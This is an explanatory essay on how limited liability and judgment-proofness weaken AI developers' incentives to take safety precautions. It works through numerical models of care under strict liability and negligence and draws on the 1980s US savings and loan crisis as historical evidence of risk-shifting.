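# Judgment-proof AI developers: limited liability and the incentive to shift risk

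## Limited liability and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot fully pay the damages that a court orders, or may one day order, it to pay. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets and no debts causes $100 billion of harm, and the victims sue and win. They can take the $10 billion, and the owners lose everything they invested, but limited liability means the owners don't have to pay the other $90 billion. The victims bear that loss unless the public helps them.

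The owners can work out before any accident that they would lose at most $10 billion, whether the harm is $20 billion or $100 billion. A precaution against the larger accident is therefore worth less to them than to the people the accident would harm. A firm can be judgment-proof for large accidents but not for smaller ones. The same company could easily pay for $1 billion of harm, so its owners have the ordinary reasons to be careful about accidents of that size.

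Whether AI developers could pay for the harm they cause is in question because that harm might range from single injuries to catastrophes. An established developer could pay for many single injuries, such as one to a user who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, though a small start-up might not. Among possible catastrophes, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, mentions new biological weapons, sabotage of power grids and loss of control over AI systems. For scale, Friedman cites estimates for two past disasters: Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman doubts that any AI firm could cover damages this large alone. That is plainly right for $16 trillion but less certain for $125 billion, since a few of the richest technology companies might come close. Friedman also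 attributes weak spending on safety to the race between developers and to slow regulators, so inability to pay is at most one cause among several.

### How liability makes firms careful

Tort law, the law of accidents and other wrongs, lets victims recover their losses from whoever caused them. This also gives potential wrongdoers a financial reason to be careful. If a chemical plant's owners must pay for the harm from every leak, then a precaution that costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) leaves them $2 million better off. They will keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the expected harm it prevents, which is also the best stopping point for society as a whole.

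Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, explains why these two basic rules should in theory produce the same amount of care. A strictly liable firm compares the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent, because it pays for both. Under negligence, a court makes that comparison and sets a standard, which the firm meets because it then owes no damages.

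In practice, strict liability and negligence differ in two ways. The first is how much a court needs to know. Under strict liability it needs to know only how much harm the injurer did, but under negligence it must also determine how careful the injurer was and should have been, and it cannot include in that standard any precaution it cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror; a company's internal testing could be just as hard to reconstruct. The second difference is in how much of a dangerous activity takes place. Some accidents happen despite proper care. A strictly liable firm pays for those too and raises its prices accordingly, whereas a firm under negligence does not, so it sells more of the dangerous product than it would if it bore the full cost. Negligence is nonetheless the dominant rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to unusually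 dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

Under both strict liability and negligence, a firm takes care because it expects to pay if it does not. When the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets, the most it can expect to pay is the value of those assets, so it tends to take less care. This decline begins as soon as there is a shortfall under strict liability, but only after a larger shortfall under negligence.

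### What limited liability protects, and why it exists

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its debts. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) give the example of a person who buys $100 of stock and risks only that $100. The company itself still owes its debts in full, and all its assets can be used to pay them.

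Without limited liability, an investor with $1 million in savings who bought $100 of stock in each of fifty companies would risk the whole million on every one of them. Spreading money across many companies, which normally makes an investor safer, would increase the risk. It would be sensible to hold very few stocks and watch the managers closely. Investors would also have reason to watch the other shareholders, because creditors would collect from the richer ones whatever the poorer ones could not pay. A share would then be worth less to a wealthy buyer than to a poor one, so it could have no single market price. Managers would turn down worthwhile but uncertain projects, such as new products, for fear of ruining their investors.

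Without limited liability, it would be more expensive to raise money for anything risky. Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that companies would try to write limited liability into their contracts if the law did not provide it. They also point out that abolishing it would not remove the underlying problem, since an owner with full personal liability can still cause more harm than he or she could ever pay for, and can then go bankrupt. Limited liability reduces the maximum that victims can collect, but that amount would still be limited by the owners' wealth without it.

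### Who gets paid when the money runs out

An American company that cannot pay its debts has two main ways to file for bankruptcy. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells what the company owns and distributes the money. In Chapter 11, the company negotiates a plan with its creditors and often stays in business. Justice Breyer set out the basic order of payment in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017). Secured creditors come first. They are lenders with collateral, which is particular property whose value goes to them if the borrower does not pay. Next come certain special claims, such as those for taxes and wages, and then general unsecured creditors. Shareholders come last and receive nothing until everyone above them has been paid in full. A Chapter 11 plan can depart from this order unless a class of creditors that loses by the change objects.

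Tort victims are general unsecured creditors. Baird's *The Importance of Priority* groups them with small suppliers and unpaid workers. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate*, which governs liquidation, these creditors share whatever is left in proportion to what the company owes them. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of the victim's actual loss as punishment, rank below all of these claims, so victims seldom collect them from a failed company.

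Suppose the $10 billion company from the opening example had borrowed $4 billion from a bank, with its buildings and equipment as collateral, and owed its suppliers another $2 billion. Leaving aside taxes, wages and legal fees, the money would go as follows.

| Claimant | Owed | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with collateral | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Victims | $100 billion | $5.88 billion |
| Suppliers | $2 billion | $0.12 billion |
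| Shareholders | whatever remains | nothing |

The victims now collect about six cents on the dollar instead of ten. The shareholders also had less to lose, only $4 billion, because the other $6 billion in the company was borrowed. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this holds generally. For a given amount of capital, the more a firm borrows, the less its owners stand to lose from an accident and the weaker their reason to spend money on preventing one.

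Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, found that the treatment of tort claimants and secured lenders differs sharply between countries, although shareholders come last in a liquidation in every country they know of.

### Creditors who could set terms and creditors who could not

The bank and the victims in the table are both creditors, but only the bank chose to be one. Before lending, it could study the company's business and charge a higher interest rate if it was riskier. It could also demand collateral or covenants, which are terms that forbid the borrower from, for example, taking on more debt or paying large dividends. Easterbrook and Fischel infer that a company cannot shift risk to voluntary creditors for free, because it pays them in advance for the freedom to take risks.

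A pedestrian hit by the company's truck had no such chance. The pedestrian is an involuntary creditor, someone the company owes money because it harmed them, who never agreed to lend and could not set terms. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez argue that where creditors cannot adjust their terms, the order of payment may help a firm shift its risks onto them. *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that ranking victims behind financial lenders encourages firms to rely too heavily on secured debt.

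Bebchuk and Fried (1997), in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, think it is hard to defend paying secured creditors first. Commercial law does not normally let a borrower move a creditor behind another without the consent of the creditor being moved, yet a company does this to its future victims every time it gives a bank collateral. As one remedy, they suggest that a secured lender should outrank only the unsecured creditors who agreed to it. Their critics reply that lenders would then finance fewer worthwhile projects or find ways around the rule.

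Customers fall in between. They chose to deal with the company, and if they knew how dangerous each product was, they would pay less for the more dangerous ones. That would give the maker a reason to take care even without liability. Shavell shows that this incentive fails when buyers cannot tell one firm's product from another's, because a maker that spends more on safety then cannot charge more for it.

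Easterbrook and Fischel accept that firms shift some harm onto involuntary creditors, but they think others have exaggerated the cost, since companies buy liability insurance. Investors can spread their money over many firms, while managers have only one career, so managers want the company to survive a lawsuit and have a reason to insure it. Insurance is, however, a poor bargain for anyone who could not pay the full liability anyway. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability is paying for $90,000 of cover against losses they would never have borne. Easterbrook and Fischel's argument is weakest for catastrophes, because they concede that firms facing extremely large losses may choose not to insure and that policies exclude very large losses.

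Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability toward lenders and others who contract with the firm but end it for torts, so that each shareholder pays a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to his or her holding. Shareholders would then have much less need to worry about each other's wealth. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that collecting from shareholders could take thousands of lawsuits, and would instead make the people who controlled the business at the time of the wrongful act pay. LoPucki also cites an estimate that the risks limited liability shifts onto others cost the economy 20% of GDP. Others call the problem exaggerated, so its size is unsettled, and Hansmann and Kraakman admitted that their own evidence did not settle it.

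### Three kinds of behavior

An owner whose losses are capped may respond in three ways, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The simplest way for a firm to shift risk is to take too little care. It carries on the same business but spends less on inspections, testing or staff than it would if it had to pay for every accident.

Limited liability may also lead owners to choose riskier businesses and projects. Shareholders collect the whole gain when a risky project succeeds but bear only part of the loss when it fails, so they may prefer it to a safe project that is worth more overall. Hansmann and Kraakman note that a hazardous company can be a good investment for its shareholder even when its value to society is negative. Too much money then flows into dangerous industries, even if each firm in them is careful.

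Shielding assets reduces what victims can collect after an accident, and it need not change the odds of the accident itself. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* sorts such strategies by type, including those that use secured debt and those that depend on who owns the assets. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Jevic* includes an example of the use of secured debt. A buyer acquires a company for $50 million, using $10 million of its own money and $40 million borrowed against the company's assets. The old shareholders leave with the $50 million. If the company later fails, the lender has first claim on the remaining assets, ahead of the other creditors who had counted on them. Courts can undo some of these transfers if the company did not receive fair value.

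Owners can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, or close the company early. American state law commonly lets victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, but some hazards take longer than that to appear. Shielding encourages the other two kinds of behavior, because owners who have moved their money out of reach have even less to lose from carelessness or a bad bet.

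### Deterrence and compensation

Friedman identifies two failures that result when a firm cannot pay. Underdeterrence means that the firm has too little reason to prevent harm, and undercompensation means that victims do not recover their losses. In the opening example, both result from the same $90 billion shortfall, but they can occur separately. A company with few assets may be very careful because its managers are conscientious or value their reputations, yet still be unable to compensate victims if an accident happens.

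A remedy can also deter carelessness without compensating victims, or compensate them without deterring carelessness. If a firm had to pay the state for the harm it caused, and the state kept the money, the firm would have a strong incentive to be careful but the victims would get nothing. If victims held their own accident insurance, they would recover their losses, but the firm would have no incentive to be careful. Liability insurance for the firm achieves both aims only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and sets premiums accordingly. If the insurer can't observe this, more cover means more money for victims but possibly less care by the firm.

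Liability is also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If compensation were the only aim, a public fund or ordinary accident insurance might well provide it more cheaply, so the case for liability depends largely on the accidents it prevents. Prevention matters even more in the worst disasters, where many of the victims are dead.

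## A hypothetical developer: how care falls as assets fall short of harm

Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, worked out how much care a firm takes when it could not pay for an accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, built a more general model, which most later work starts from. Shavell credits Summers with analyzing one of the main results, that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability.

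In Shavell's model a firm can cause an accident, and its victims can do nothing to prevent it. The firm chooses how much care to take, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each further dollar of care achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm h, and the firm has assets y. Society wants to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is

x + p(x)h.

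A strictly liable firm can't pay more than it has, so it minimizes

x + p(x)min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If the firm could pay in full, the two expressions are the same and it takes the right amount of care. If not, it behaves as if the accident would do harm of only y.

### Care under strict liability

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model that could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. With no safety work, the probability of disaster is 5%, and every $347 million spent on care halves the remaining risk. With h and x in billions of dollars, h = 100 and p(x) = 0.05e^(−2x). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how quickly safety spending reduces AI risk. The developer has no debts and no insurance. It is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as a cost of $10 million. It decides only how careful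 to be, not whether to swap a safe project for a riskier one.

An extra dollar of care lowers the expected harm by 2p(x)h dollars, because the slope of e^(−2x) is −2 times its value. More care is worth its cost until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when p(x) = 1/(2h). With h = 100, the socially optimal risk is therefore 1/200, or 0.5%. Reducing the risk from 5% to 0.5% is a tenfold cut, so e^(2x) = 10 and x = ½ ln 10, or about 1.15.

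A developer with at least $100 billion makes the same calculation as society. A developer with $30 billion counts the harm as $30 billion instead of $100 billion. It spends ½ ln 3, or about $0.55 billion, on care, which reduces the risk to 1/60, or about 1.67%. A developer with $10 billion would stop at 1/20, which is the 5% risk it started with, so it spends nothing.

| Assets ($ billion) | Care | Risk of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Care plus expected harm |
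|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1.15 | 0.50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 1.00% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 1.67% | 1.67 | 0.50 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.00% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

The developer expects to pay $500 million in damages in every row. A poorer developer causes disasters more often but loses less in each, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. The victims bear all of the additional expected harm, which is $4.5 billion in the bottom row. Halving the assets exactly doubles the risk here because of the formula chosen for p(x). Shavell proved that, in general, a strictly liable firm takes no care if its assets are below some level, and that above that level its care rises with its assets.

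Liability is the developer's only reason for care in the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces also push developers to take care when a product injures the people who buy it, but much less when a catastrophe strikes people outside the market. The table therefore fits a release that endangers strangers better than one that endangers subscribers. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also lists reasons AI developers might be less careful than the table implies, such as a race for market share and overconfident founders.

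### Care under negligence

Suppose the court sets the negligence standard at the efficient level, $1.15 billion. The developer can comply, at a total cost of 1.15, or breach the standard and risk paying damages. If it breaches, its lowest total cost is what it would spend on care under strict liability, ½ ln(y/10), where y is its assets, plus the expected payment of 0.50. With assets of 30 this total is 1.05, so the developer breaches. With assets of 50 it is 1.30, so the developer complies. The two options cost the same when ½ ln(y/10) = 0.65, which gives y = 36.8.

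A developer with $37 billion therefore takes full care under negligence, even though it could pay for little more than a third of the disaster. The threshold is the harm divided by e whenever risk falls exponentially with spending, as it does here and in an example from *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003). Other risk formulas would give different fractions, but Shavell showed that the threshold is always below the harm.

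Negligence does better because meeting the standard removes the developer's liability altogether, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes it less likely. For the developer with $50 billion, raising care from 0.80 to 1.15 costs $350 million. This lowers its expected payment by only $250 million under strict liability, so it isn't worth doing, but by the full $500 million under negligence. Negligence makes no difference below the threshold, where developers with $30 billion or $10 billion breach the standard and take exactly the care shown in the table. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the threshold would be $368 billion, so negligence is a remedy for moderate shortfalls but not for extreme ones.

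The advantage also depends on how courts treat causation. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) analyzes a version of negligence in which a careless firm pays only for the accidents that proper care would have prevented. If careless, the developer with $50 billion would cause a disaster 1% of the time but pay only for the half of those disasters that proper care would have prevented. Breach would cost it $0.80 billion in care plus $0.25 billion in expected damages, less than the $1.15 billion it costs to comply. In the basic model, negligence then produces the same care as strict liability. How much this matters for AI depends on how often a developer could prove that more testing would not have helped, which would probably be difficult after a novel disaster.

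### Setting a standard for a new technology

To set the standard at $1.15 billion, a court would have to know how much each additional dollar of safety work reduces the risk. If it set the standard too low, at $600 million, every developer with more than about $12 billion in assets would comply, but none would do more, and the risk would be 1.5% even for a developer that could pay for the whole disaster. Strict liability would then work better for any developer with more than $33 billion. If the court set the standard at $1.5 billion, only developers with at least $74 billion would comply, and the rest would revert to the levels of care in the table.

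This second result means that a lower standard can produce more care, which is Ganuza and Gomez's main finding. If the court asked the developer with $30 billion for just under $1.05 billion of care instead of $1.15 billion, complying would become cheaper for it than not complying. Its care would almost double, from $0.55 billion to $1.05 billion, and the risk would fall from 1.67% to 0.61%. Ganuza and Gomez accept that their rule fails when injurers can choose how many assets to hold, because it rewards them for holding fewer. They recommend it mainly for the everyday accidents of individuals. The rule suits AI developers poorly because they can decide how much money to keep in the company that releases a model.

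American courts would apply negligence to AI developers under current law. According to an article in Lawfare, developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably endanger. It is much less clear what that duty requires. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that AI has no single authoritative federal standard of care and expects courts to assemble one from several sources. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that lawyers have had trouble saying what the standard of care is for software in general.

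Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers, because it is flexible enough for models that people use in many different ways. One of Ramakrishnan's proposals would let a jury hear a case without further evidence that the developer had been careless if an AI model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. But Ramakrishnan also expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that government regulation is urgently needed as well. This discouragement is a serious problem for the economic model, which treats p(x) as known, because AI developers would largely have to find it out themselves.

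### Too many releases

Judgment-proof firms also engage in dangerous activities that they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility might neglect safety at the plant, and perhaps it should not have built the plant at all.

A firm goes ahead with an activity when its benefit exceeds its own costs, x + p(x)y, but the activity is worthwhile for society only if the benefit exceeds the full cost, x + p(x)h. For the developer with $30 billion, releasing the model costs $1.05 billion, of which $0.55 billion is care and $0.50 billion is expected damages. If it expects to earn $1.3 billion from the release, it goes ahead, although the release would cost society $1.65 billion even with the best possible care and costs $2.22 billion with the care this developer actually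 takes. A developer with $10 billion would go ahead for anything over $500 million, at a cost to society of $5 billion. The same reasoning applies to every later release and every expansion to new users, and the same assets are all that is available to pay damages from any of them.

A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem, since it encourages too much activity even among firms that could pay in full. A developer that meets the standard of care will release a model worth $1.2 billion to it, because it doesn't pay for the $500 million of expected harm that remains. Shavell notes that a lack of assets makes this tendency worse.

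The calculation counts only what the developer earns, but a model may also bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, for instance through medical research. A developer that bore all of the harm but received only part of the benefit would hold back releases that society wants. Ramakrishnan counts negligence's greater sensitivity to such benefits in its favor. Judgment-proofness might do some good by offsetting this tendency to hold back, but it would be a poorly targeted subsidy. It is worth most to the developers with the fewest assets and the most dangerous models, and there is no reason to think that their models are also the most useful.

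### Safety spending that comes out of the victims' money

Shavell treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But most of an AI developer's safety work costs money, and money spent before an accident is no longer there for victims to claim. Beard (1990) showed that, as a result, a firm facing insolvency can take too much care rather than too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain the effect with a simpler model. If an accident would take everything the firm has left, a dollar already spent on care costs it nothing in that event, because it would have lost the dollar anyway. The firm bears the cost only if there is no accident, so the dollar's expected cost is 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. If that probability is 40%, each dollar of care has an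 expected cost of 60 cents.

The discount is tiny for a rare catastrophe. In the worked example, the risk is never above 5%, so the developer never saves more than five cents on the dollar. If it has $30 billion in assets, allowing for the discount changes its care by less than $1 million. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) observe in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that excessive care can occur even when the accident is very unlikely. The developer in this example does take too much care if it has between about $100.65 billion and $101.15 billion, but the excess is negligible, at most about $2.5 million.

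Beard's exception is more relevant to a small AI company that is likely to be sued over a more ordinary injury and has assets roughly equal to the claim. Such a company might well spend heavily on safety, partly with money that would otherwise have gone to the victims. Miceli and Segerson add that it might even spend so much that its remaining assets would not cover the cost of suing it. A company whose assets are below that cost from the start has no reason to take any care, because nobody will sue.

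When care costs money, the comparison between the two liability rules can change as well. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) found that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence, for both corporations and risk-averse individuals. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach a similar result for firms that would otherwise take too little care, using the version of negligence in which a careless firm pays only for the harm its carelessness caused. Under that version, a firm pays damages less often than under strict liability, so less of its safety spending comes out of money it would have lost anyway. In the worked example, the developer with $50 billion spends only about $2.5 million more on care under strict liability, so this effect is not a strong reason to prefer either rule for catastrophes.

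### Owners who dislike risk

A risk-averse person minds a large loss more than its probability alone would justify. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that among such people, some who could not pay in full for an accident take more care than some who could. If an accident would take everything a person has, more wealth means more to lose, so care rises with wealth. Once a person could pay in full, more wealth leaves them further from ruin after an accident, so they may become less careful as they get richer. In Friehe's numerical example, the harm is 10, and people with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than people with 15.6 or more.

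Two things limit what this means for AI developers. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, which is reasonable for a company whose shareholders own many other stocks. It is less clearly reasonable for a company controlled by founders who have most of their wealth in it, or by managers worried about their careers. More importantly, the unusually careful people in Friehe's example could pay for at least 90% of the harm, while a developer with $30 billion facing a $100 billion disaster could pay for only 30%. Risk aversion might make the developer more careful than the table suggests, but it would still take only $30 billion of the harm into account.

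### Making a disaster smaller

So far care has meant preventing the accident. Some precautions instead reduce the damage an accident does, without changing its probability. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) gives the example of lifeboats, which don't prevent a shipwreck but save many of the people on board. For an AI developer, a comparable precaution might be a system that detects misuse of a released model and shuts off access within hours.

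Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, y, the firm pays y however large the harm is. If it spends z on reducing the harm, its expected cost is z + py. This cost doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so every dollar of z is a loss to the firm unless the spending brings the harm below y. In an example by Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, a firm has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. When it cuts back on precautions, the harm doubles from 120 to 240. The expected harm rises from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected liability stays at 10.

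Suppose the shut-off system costs $400 million and would reduce the disaster from $100 billion to $40 billion. At the 1.67% risk chosen by the developer with $30 billion, it would lower the expected harm by $1 billion, so buying it would clearly benefit society. But the developer would gain nothing, because a $40 billion disaster would bankrupt it just as a $100 billion one would. The same would be true of a system that reduced a $10 trillion disaster to $1 trillion.

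If the system worked better and reduced the disaster to $20 billion, the developer could pay in full and keep $10 billion. At a 1.67% risk of disaster, keeping that $10 billion is worth about $167 million, which is less than the system costs, so the developer still doesn't buy it. It would need assets of about $44.5 billion before buying became cheaper, even though $20 billion would cover the smaller disaster. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that this pattern is general. When a precaution reduces the size of the harm but not its probability, a firm takes either the efficient amount or none.

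A firm that neglects such precautions may also spend too much on prevention. With the better system in place, the best plan for society would include only $350 million of further prevention, leaving a 2.5% risk of a $20 billion disaster and an expected harm of $500 million. The developer with $30 billion buys no system and spends $550 million on prevention instead. Disasters are less likely than under the better plan, but each costs five times as much, and the expected harm is $1.67 billion. Of all the findings that insolvent firms can be too careful, this one seems the most relevant to AI catastrophes. A developer could have an impressive record of testing its models before release and still have almost nothing in place to limit the harm if one of them caused a disaster.

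Many real precautions make a disaster both less likely and smaller. Releasing a model to a few users first makes the developer more likely to find a flaw in time and limits how many people the flaw can hurt. The developer has some reason to take such precautions, because they reduce its chance of losing its assets, but it gives no weight to the benefit of a smaller disaster.

Negligence could help considerably, and Dari Mattiacci and de Geest conclude that it is the best remedy for precautions that reduce harm. If the standard of care required the better shut-off system and $350 million of prevention, complying would cost the developer about $750 million, while the cheapest breach would cost it $1.05 billion. It would therefore comply, as would any developer with more than about $16 billion in assets. But a court could set that standard only if someone had already shown that such a system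 was feasible and worth its price, and a developer that is better off without the system has little reason to find out.

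## American savings and loans in the 1980s: why owners with little to lose take bigger risks

So far the developer has only chosen how careful to be. Owners whose losses are capped may also choose riskier projects, which economists call asset substitution or risk-shifting. The standard reference is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). The classic version involves a loan rather than an accident.

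Suppose a firm owes a lender $80 million and can choose between two projects. The safe one will certainly leave it with $100 million. The gamble is equally likely to leave it with $150 million or $30 million.

| Outcome ($ million) | Firm's assets | Lender receives | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gamble succeeds | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Gamble fails | 30 | 30 | 0 |
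| Gamble, on average | 90 | 55 | 35 |

The gamble is worth $10 million less than the safe project, but the owners expect $35 million from it instead of $20 million. The lender expects to lose $25 million, of which $15 million goes to the owners and $10 million is wasted. Owners who had to cover the shortfall would expect only $10 million from the gamble, so they would choose the safe project.

Once the bad outcome is below $80 million, the owners don't care how bad it is. They would even prefer an equal chance of $121 million or nothing, which is worth $60.5 million on average, to a certain $100 million. Their choice also depends on how much the firm owes. If it owed less than $50 million, they would choose the safe project. If it owed $110 million, the safe project would leave them with nothing, while the original gamble would give them an even chance of $40 million. The owners of an insolvent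 firm have nothing to lose, so any gamble that might make the firm solvent is better for them than playing safe.

### Owning stock as an option

The San Francisco Fed's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) describes a company's stock as a call option on its assets, an idea from Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton's work on option prices. A call option is the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a set price. When an indebted company's debt falls due, its shareholders can pay it off and keep the assets, or walk away if the assets are worth less than the debt. If the assets are worth V and the debt is D, the shareholders' stake is then worth max(V − D, 0). The model of care has the same form, since the owners of a firm with assets y that does harm h keep max(y − h, 0).

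An option becomes more valuable when the price of the underlying asset is less predictable, because its holder gains from a large rise and can ignore a large fall. A project that leaves the firm with either $130 million or $70 million, at equal odds, is worth $100 million on average, the same as the safe project, but it raises the value of the owners' stake from $20 million to $25 million. If the outcomes are $150 million and $50 million, the stake rises to $35 million.

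Lenders know that owners with little to lose take bigger risks. A lender that foresaw the gamble in the table would pay only $55 million for the firm's promise to repay $80 million (ignoring interest), so the owners would bear the $10 million of waste themselves. The owners would be better off if they could promise not to gamble, and a covenant in the loan contract lets them do so. Asset substitution is therefore most harmful when creditors cannot set terms or have no reason to.

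### Insolvent thrifts and insured depositors

American savings and loan associations (thrifts) took deposits from households and lent the money to homebuyers, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. The following figures come from *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The industry's capital, excluding intangible assets, fell from 5.3% of total assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent on this measure. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion.

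The government let most of them stay open and hoped that lower interest rates would rescue them. Regulators cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and relaxed the accounting rules, while Congress and several states let thrifts enter new lines of business. Founders could put in $2 million and have a thrift with $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. Their own stake would then be about 15 cents for every $100 of assets.

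An ordinary lender would have refused to lend to such a firm or charged it a high interest rate. But a thrift's main lenders were its depositors, and in 1980 Congress raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Insured depositors lost nothing if the thrift failed, so they had no reason to ask what it did with their money. Deposits went to whichever thrift paid the most interest, often through brokers who moved them in bulk. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks and grew from $13 million in assets to over $300 million between 1981 and 1983, before failing in March 1984.

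Home loans and other mortgages fell from 78% of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986. Thrifts bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks most failures after 1982 probably resulted from risky loans to property developers. Federal law now let thrifts lend the full appraised value of a project. Many of these loans came without a personal guarantee, so the property developer could walk away from the debt too. A thrift could also lend the borrower the money to pay the loan's fees and interest. This might add $280,000 to a two-year loan of $1 million, and the thrift could count the fee as income immediately. The loan therefore looked profitable before the borrower had paid anything, and a fast-growing thrift could use new loans to hide old losses.

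Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and property prices in the oil states fell with them. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), counted 1,043 thrift failures from 1986 to 1995 and put the total cost at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of that, and the thrift industry paid the rest. The total was about six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983.

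Gambling by owners explains only part of the increase. Curry and Shibut also list regional recessions, a 1986 change in the tax treatment of commercial property and a shortage of examiners. Some of the new owners committed fraud, and others, including dentists, had never run a financial institution. It is hard to tell from losses alone whether a thrift gambled or was merely incompetent, so comparing thrifts whose owners had different incentives gives better evidence.

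### Shareholder-owned and mutual thrifts

Shareholders owned some thrifts, and depositors owned others, called mutuals. Sharma explains in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022) that shareholders can gain from risky loans at the expense of the depositors or their insurer. The owners of a mutual are also its depositors, so they gain nothing by shifting risk from one group to the other.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that the profits of shareholder-owned thrifts varied more than those of mutual thrifts between 1982 and 1988. When a mutual converted to shareholder ownership, it tended to put more money into risky assets, and its profits became more variable. Esty's *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997) follows two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One converted, adopted a riskier strategy,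 and made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed.

Both types of thrift had insured deposits, so deposit insurance alone did not cause the risk-taking, which also required owners who could keep the profits. One weakness of this evidence is that thrifts chose whether to convert, and people who already planned to take risks had a good reason to do so.

Sharma's own test avoids some of this problem because it uses a change in government policy. Until 1989 the FSLIC often kept failed thrifts open with public money. The agency that replaced it could at first only close or sell them, so shareholders could expect to lose their investment if their thrift failed. Shareholder-owned thrifts then moved into safer assets relative to mutuals. Sharma estimates that if rescues had continued, these thrifts would have held $4.5 billion less in securities, which are relatively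 safe, and made $2.14 billion more in loans. However, their lending for construction and land development rose slightly.

A similar gap appeared in the next housing crash. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, a 2025 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that mutuals failed far less often than shareholder-owned thrifts between 2007 and 2013. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for local economic conditions and other differences between the thrifts. Among loan types, only a concentration in construction and land development loans predicted failure.

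### Bankers with more of their own wealth at stake

If capped losses encourage gambling, owners and managers who stand to lose more should gamble less. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, tested this with New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New marital property laws reduced this liability by protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law took effect. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts at stake if one married before the law and the other after.

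Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They were also slower to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. That pattern is hard to explain by youth alone, though the recently married may also have been more reckless because of their youth or for other reasons.

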